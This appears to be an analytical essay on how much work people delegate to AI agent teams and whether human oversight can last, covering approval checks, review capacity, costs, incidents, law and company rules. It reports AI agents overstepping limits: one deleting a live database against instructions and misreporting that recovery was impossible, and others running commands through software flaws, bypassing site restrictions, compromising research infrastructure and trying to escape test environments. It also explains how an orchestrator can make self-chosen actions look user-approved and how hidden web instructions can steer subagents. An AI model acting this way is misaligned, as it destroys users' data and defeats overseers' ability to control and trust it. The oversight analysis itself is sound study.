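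The compiler passed 99% of most test suites but was still unfinished. It produced slow code and relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux, and by the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never checked themselves. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, highlights a similar point from compiler expert Chris Lattner's review, that designing code and maintaining it over the long term become more important when AI automates the writing.

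*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the largest of the three projects, which used an early version of that model. One lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. In September, a researcher and dozens of agents had taken 11 days to produce the first such proof. The new team used a third as many output tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long.

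The second team had an advantage in this comparison because it used a newer model and had 47 proved lemmas (intermediate results) from the September project. People also gave it a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and a one-sentence sketch of the standard route. Researchers made one agent the leader but did not otherwise direct the work or tell the agents how to organize it. The only messages during the run were 19 automatic reminders of the time left, which also encouraged the lead agent to keep going.

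Someone who watched the whole run would have had less than two minutes for each agent. This hardly matters for the correctness of the proof, because Lean checks every step no matter who planned it. People mainly need to confirm that the final statement and its definitions mean what they should. Most software has no comparable check. Lean also doesn't detect whether an agent did something unsafe while working, so Anthropic kept the agents off the internet, had a model check each command and file edit before it ran, and reviewed the team's actions separately.

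Teams of agents have also built commercial products. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang on how Codex agents wrote all the code for the company's ChatGPT advertising product. Engineers supplied several layers of tests, isolated environments and batch reviews of changes, but still had to deal with poor code and unsafe actions. On a smaller scale, Zehentleitner's *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window* (2026) describes building an application in 78 hours with seven agents, one of which coordinated the work. This took 20 to 24 hours of his own time, or at least 15 minutes for each hour of building.

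### Who authorized a subagent's task

Suppose the owner asks for email reminders, and the orchestrator decides that an old patient table is in the way and tells a subagent to delete it. The deletion is clearly the orchestrator's own idea in its own session, but the subagent sees the instruction where the user's message would normally be, so the owner seems to have requested it.

The approval system in Claude Code's auto mode uses the user's messages to judge what the user has allowed. An orchestrator undermines this system when it names an exact action and its target, because that makes an action it chose itself appear to have the user's explicit permission.

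Anthropic therefore has the reviewing model check the task when the orchestrator hands it out, while the model can still compare it with what the user said and refuse the handoff. The subagent's actions then go through the usual review, but with the orchestrator's instruction in place of the user's, so these later checks are less likely to catch a problem the first one missed. The handoff check has to judge whether the user consented to the task, which was the reviewing model's main weakness in Anthropic's tests. The published results don't include a separate miss rate for handoffs.

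Another check takes place when the subagent finishes, because a subagent given a harmless task could still have read a web page with hidden instructions and followed them. The reviewing model looks at everything the subagent did and adds a warning to the results if it finds a problem. The orchestrator still receives the results and has to decide how to respond. The warning can't undo actions the subagent has already taken, such as deleting a table.

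Tomašev and colleagues propose stricter limits on what an agent can pass on, in a framework where a subagent would get only the permissions it needs for its own part of the task and would lose them if its behavior became suspicious. The worker that writes the reminder text would have no access to patient records, whatever the orchestrator told it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes similar rules that access-control software could enforce. The owner could allow only one further level of delegation, restrict access to certain data, set an expiry date or require approval from several people. These limits are useful because they don't depend on a model's judgment of what the owner meant.

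*Intelligent AI Delegation* also proposes "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. These are points where an agent would have to either accept full responsibility for everything done below it or stop and ask the person for new authority. An AI agent can't pay compensation, so a company would presumably have to accept the liability. Stopping to ask is simpler for the clinic's owner, who could require it before any agent emails patients or deletes their data.

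Tomašev and colleagues give another reason for agents to question their instructions. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of requests that someone carries out without thinking. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass through all of them. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is unclear in context and ask about it, but warn that people will stop reading such questions if they get too many. The paper proposes this framework but doesn't test whether agents can find this balance.

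### What a person one level up can see and correct

The owner who sets one goal a day can still read the orchestrator's plan. Its forty one-line descriptions take about ten minutes to read, at 15 seconds each. Reading them is enough to notice that online cancellation is missing, or that the plan includes a function the clinic doesn't want, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong detail in a worker's instruction. The descriptions may also be out of date by the afternoon, because the orchestrator changes the plan as results come in. The owner could therefore require approval for any new piece that needs more access or changes what patients can do.

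Some errors are easier to find by checking the whole system than by checking each part. Two planners in Cursor's system sometimes built the same concept in different ways because neither knew about the other, which Lin calls "split-brain design". One part of the clinic's website might store appointments in local time and another in universal time. Each part could pass its own tests, but the website could still send reminders an hour early. A test that books an appointment and follows it through to the reminder would expose the mistake, even if nobody had read the code for either part.

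A mistake in the orchestrator's understanding can be harder to find because it may spread to both the code and the tests. If the orchestrator wrongly assumes that all appointments last half an hour, the owner might see forty completed tasks and no failed tests. To catch the mistake, someone would have to compare the website with how the clinic works.

Workers' questions may no longer reach the owner either. In the Fermat project, Anthropic told helpers to check with the lead agent when a task was unclear. This is efficient, but if a worker on the clinic website asked whether patients could cancel online, the orchestrator would answer. The owner would not get to decide, or know that anyone had asked. The orchestrator could keep a list of such decisions and send the owner the ones about how the clinic treats its patients.

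In a deeper hierarchy, the owner depends on reports about reports. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent check the agents directly below it and send a signed report upward. The signature shows who made the report and that nobody has changed it, but not that the report is correct. If each of three levels passed on nine in ten of the problems it should report, about 73% of them would reach the owner. The figure would be lower if agents built on the same model overlooked the same problems.

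Osmani describes a related habit, "summary substitution", in which people accept an agent's summary instead of reviewing the work. He recommends that agents also supply the code changes, test results and known gaps. The owner won't have time to read all of this for forty pieces, but could choose a few at random and trace each from the original goal through the orchestrator's instruction to the finished code. If the orchestrator had added a deletion that the owner never requested, the owner would see it in the instruction, even if the worker had done exactly what it was told.

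## Whether an intermediate subgoal size can last

An owner who sets one goal for an orchestrator spends about a third of the time that forty separate instructions would take. If two companies build websites for clinics, the one that delegates in larger pieces can charge less, and the other then has a reason to do the same. Several writers expect this competitive pressure to eventually remove people from most decisions.

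### What could stay the same

Whether an intermediate subgoal size can last depends on what "last" means. People could keep delegating subgoals of a fixed size, such as one-day features, however capable agents become. Subgoals could also grow with agents' abilities but stay smaller than whole projects. Or the amount of human review per hour of work could stay fixed while subgoal size changes freely.

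At METR's latest doubling time, a 16-hour time horizon becomes a 160-hour one in about a year. The table gives the cost model's estimates of human time per hour of work with a 160-hour agent and six-minute instructions. The last column is for someone who still hands over 4.3 hours at a time, the best size for the 16-hour agent.

| Review per hour of work | Best subgoal size | Human time at the best size | Human time with 4.3-hour pieces |
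|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 15 hours | 6.8 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 1.2 minutes | 32 hours | 1.6 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| None | 231 hours | 4 seconds | 1.4 minutes |

With six minutes of review, keeping the old size adds only 28 minutes to the 40-hour clinic website, so a competitor would gain little by enlarging its pieces. If software does all the checking, the small pieces take about twenty times as much human time as pieces of the best size. Competition therefore puts little pressure on subgoal size while every company reviews the work, but much more once some companies stop.

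### The argument that competition removes people

A "tool AI" gives information or advice and leaves the action to a person, while an "agent AI" acts by itself. Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which proposes a route the driver can ignore. The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents.

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up part of a process. If people account for a share f of the total time and AI makes everything else k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

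1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

which never exceeds 1/f. A trading firm whose human supervisor takes up half the time of each decision can never trade more than twice as fast, however good its software is. Suppose the clinic's owner spends six hours on a website that the agent builds in eight. An infinitely fast agent would cut the total from 14 hours to six, and after that only cuts in the owner's time would help. Gwern concludes that the better AI gets, the more a company gains by replacing the person, perhaps even with an AI that is worse in other respects.

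People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from chess programs, grandmasters chose most of the moves at first, but players later mainly picked among the programs' suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to gather or which experiment to run. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

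Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, describes a broader process in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on that paper, argues that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because they differ, people copy and adapt the ones that do well, and some spread more widely than others. In this argument, a trait is "selfish" if it expands AI systems' influence at people's expense, even if the systems don't intend this.

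For example, one coding agent might ask the clinic's owner ten questions a day and another only two. The second agent would be more convenient, so more people would buy it, and its developer would build the next version on it. After several rounds of this, agents would make most decisions alone, although nobody had intended to give them control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and several co-authors, makes a related argument. Even incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over society's main systems, such as the economy and government, and this could end in an existential catastrophe without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI system. Each move from delegating functions to features to projects could make sense for the person who makes it, but people as a whole could still lose control. The paper therefore calls for regulation and international coordination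 as well as research.

### Replies to the argument

None of these arguments predicts how large subgoals will be at any given time. Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

There are also many options between giving advice and acting without limits. High-frequency trading, one of Gwern's examples, runs without human approval because nobody could approve trades that take microseconds. Trading firms delegate very long stretches of work to the software, but they limit which orders it may place and how much it may risk. Such limits can fail, as they did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, when faulty software lost about $440 million in 45 minutes.

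Chess and Go have rules that define winning, so they are poor guides to decisions that depend on what people want, such as whether patients may cancel appointments online. But an agent could learn to predict the owner's answers to such questions, and the owner might then stop answering them.

The selection argument depends on what buyers look for. If they preferred agents that are easy to check and stop, competition would favor those traits. But buyers notice an unnecessary question immediately and may never notice a poor decision the agent made without asking, so I expect the market to reward convenience more reliably than control.

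*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and co-authors. It points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A serious accident or strong political opposition could interrupt that progress, at least for a time.

So far, adoption has moved in the direction Gwern predicted, but unevenly. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports OpenAI figures on the share of active ChatGPT or Codex users at outside organizations who used Codex, which rose from almost zero in August 2025 to about 17% by June 2026. Most people in these organizations still used AI mainly as a tool.

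### Review capacity

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

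The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and had doubled after roughly nine months. But developers chose when to start, so the exact size of AI's effect is uncertain.

The company's total pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The table shows how review changed.

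| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Each reviewer's careful attention stayed roughly constant, so each change got less of it. The total number of changes tripled and the share without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many changes had no human review.

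Human reviewers slowed the work down. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size. The company responded to its limited review capacity by sending more changes through AI review and automatic approval, so the limit didn't hold output down for long.

The company had no obvious reason to reverse its cut in human review. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. A competitor that looked only at the same measures would probably cut human review too.

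Public software projects show a similar pattern among the heaviest users of agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that the human review rate fell below 30% for contributors it classes as "fleet operators". Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so some of them worked with little review anyway. Overall, AI-written changes had a review rate 8.1 percentage points lower than other changes, but this gap disappeared when the study weighted results by contributor.

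AI tools increase the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Using all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved code changes) by 180%, but projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

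They explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. If X is the amount of code, H is human effort and the two start at 1 with equal weight, a stage's output is

(½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

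Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because human effort hasn't changed.

This result supports both sides. People remain important because their work limits what gets finished, but for the same reason a company gains a lot if it can automate that work. The size of the gain depends on what the work is. An AI reviewer could replace someone who looks for bugs, but it wouldn't help if the difficulty is deciding what is worth releasing or finding people who want it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found more new apps in four online marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

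### The cost of machine time

The heaviest users of agents spend much more on computing than the median researcher. In mid-August 2026, the top tenth of researchers at OpenAI each used more than $7,000 worth of computing a day at the company's list prices. That would pay for about 47 hours of human work at $150 an hour. By November, according to Udinmwen, the highest bills reached $23,000 a day.

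These costs haven't yet stopped people from using agents more. According to the investor Tunguz, the median OpenAI researcher's daily computing cost rose from $14 in late March to over $600 in August. At the company that He and colleagues studied, average monthly spending on Claude Code rose twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At the same rate, $856 still buys less than six hours of a person's time.

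Cost may matter more outside OpenAI. Axios reports that OpenAI's employees produced 99.8% of their output tokens with Codex instead of ChatGPT, compared with 63% at outside organizations and 16.5% among individual users. OpenAI's staff face few barriers of cost, access or training, but the data don't separate the effects of these barriers, so we can't tell from them how much more others would delegate if computing were free.

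Expensive computing limits how much work agents do more than it limits the size of each piece. Forty half-hour functions and one 20-hour feature need similar amounts of computing if the agents write the same code. Size affects the amount of computing mainly when an attempt fails. At the $17.60 of computing per hour of work assumed earlier, the cost model's best size for the 16-hour agent falls from 4.3 hours to about 3. If computing became ten times cheaper, the best size would rise to 4.1 hours.

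### Incidents and the limits that follow them

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

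After the databases were separated, people could still delegate as much work as before. The separation probably made larger tasks more attractive to delegate, because an agent that can reach only a test copy can do less harm while nobody is watching. Such a barrier is also easy to maintain, so it is likely to last.

Other limits are harder to keep because they stop useful work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior by Claude:

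- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut live web access for internal evaluations. Smaller subgoals would have offered little protection, since submitting a form takes a minute.

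That restriction applies only to Anthropic's own tests. Many customers need agents that can use the web, so a general ban would be much more expensive. Even for evaluations, Anthropic will have a reason to restore web access if it wants to know how its models behave online.

After more serious incidents in July, Anthropic added an automatic check for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. People respond to alarms instead of approving each step. Such a check can last because it takes almost no human time until something goes wrong.

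OpenAI's records show how quickly work can move around a restriction. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, then resumed under stricter controls. On August 7, it required researchers to run its Astra model in more secure environments. Computing for Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% the following week, but researchers offset about 85% of the decrease by using more computing on other models.

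A limit on one model or one kind of access doesn't necessarily reduce delegation overall, because people may use other models instead. That may be exactly what a restriction on the most dangerous model should achieve. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies had paused some training or slowed some releases, but neither was stopping.

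### Law and liability

A law can reduce competitive pressure by applying the same rule to every company. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or triaging emergency patients, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice problems, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. How much oversight is necessary depends on the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

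Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each step. It comes closest in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera with a database. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, an agent could work for a long time between instructions if a competent person could follow the work and step in. The article therefore doesn't set the size of a subgoal.

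The Act originally set these rules to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The proposal shows that lawmakers can delay a restraint before it takes effect. An agent that builds the clinic's booking website would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

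Liability affects more software. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. People who suffer certain kinds of harm from a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. This gives companies a reason to prevent damage, but they will choose whichever method works best for the money. In Anthropic's study, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, so a company or its insurer might prefer automatic checks to a person who approves every step.

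### Company rules

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models on September 14, 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) connects it to growing concern in the industry about controlling future AI. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft should guide model development from 2027.

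Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules to finish it.

These rules don't limit how long a task can be, but an agent that followed them would sometimes stop where another agent would continue. Suppose the agent building the clinic's website can't log in to the email service. Under the draft, it would have to report this and could not search for another password. If the owner then changes the plan, the project becomes two subgoals. The effect could be large in work with many access restrictions and small in an isolated test environment.

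Microsoft could revise such rules if customers preferred agents that stopped less often, and it wasn't yet using the draft in training when it published it. As an example of a promise weakening under pressure, Gwern cites the US military, which insisted that it would never use fully autonomous drones but by 2019 was discussing in its policy papers autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterward. A company's rules are more likely to last if customers demand them or competitors adopt similar ones.

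### What happened in cars and airliners

Google's self-driving car project tried partial automation in the early 2010s. It let employees commute in cars that could drive themselves on highways, provided the employees watched the road and were ready to take over. Cameras in the cars showed that the employees soon stopped paying attention. One turned around to look for a phone charger in the back seat while the car was going about 65 miles per hour. Google decided it couldn't rely on people to take over suddenly and concentrated on cars that would need no driver. The project later became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis.

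This is the best-known example of an intermediate level of automation failing, but a partially automated product can survive commercially for years even if people supervise it poorly. Tesla, General Motors and other carmakers still sell systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises, and many of these cars monitor the driver's attention. The problem Google found persists. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because regulators considered its controls on driver attention inadequate.

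Supervising a coding agent can be easier than supervising a car. A driver may have only seconds to react, while the clinic's owner can inspect a finished feature the next morning and restore an earlier version. Google's experience applies more to people who let an agent act on live systems and plan to interrupt it.

Airliners, by contrast, have kept a cockpit crew of two for about four decades, although autopilots now do most of the flying on a typical trip. In the 1950s, long-distance crews often included a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as the two pilots. Better instruments and automation removed those three jobs, and by the 1980s new airliners needed only the pilots.

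Pilots have left more of the work to the machine over time, but the amount of human attention for each flight has stayed fixed, in large part because of regulation. The United States requires at least two pilots on scheduled airliners, so an airline can't undercut its competitors by flying with one. A 2025 study for the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded that nobody could yet show that having one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise is as safe as having two.

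Gwern doubts that pilots make flying safer overall, since human error causes most accidents. But accident statistics leave out the flights on which a pilot prevented an accident, so they can't settle the question. Pilots train regularly for emergencies in simulators, which partly makes up for the practice that automation takes away. Most people who supervise coding agents have no comparable training.

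The two-pilot rule is easier to sustain than a similar rule for software would be. Two salaries are a small cost when split among 180 passengers, and an inspector can count the people in a cockpit. Requiring a person to spend six minutes reviewing each hour of an agent's work would add a much larger share to the cost of that work. It would also be hard to enforce, because someone can leave a page of code open for six minutes without reading it. A regulator could more easily require human approval for a short list of actions, such as deleting patient records, and let companies choose how much work to delegate between approvals.
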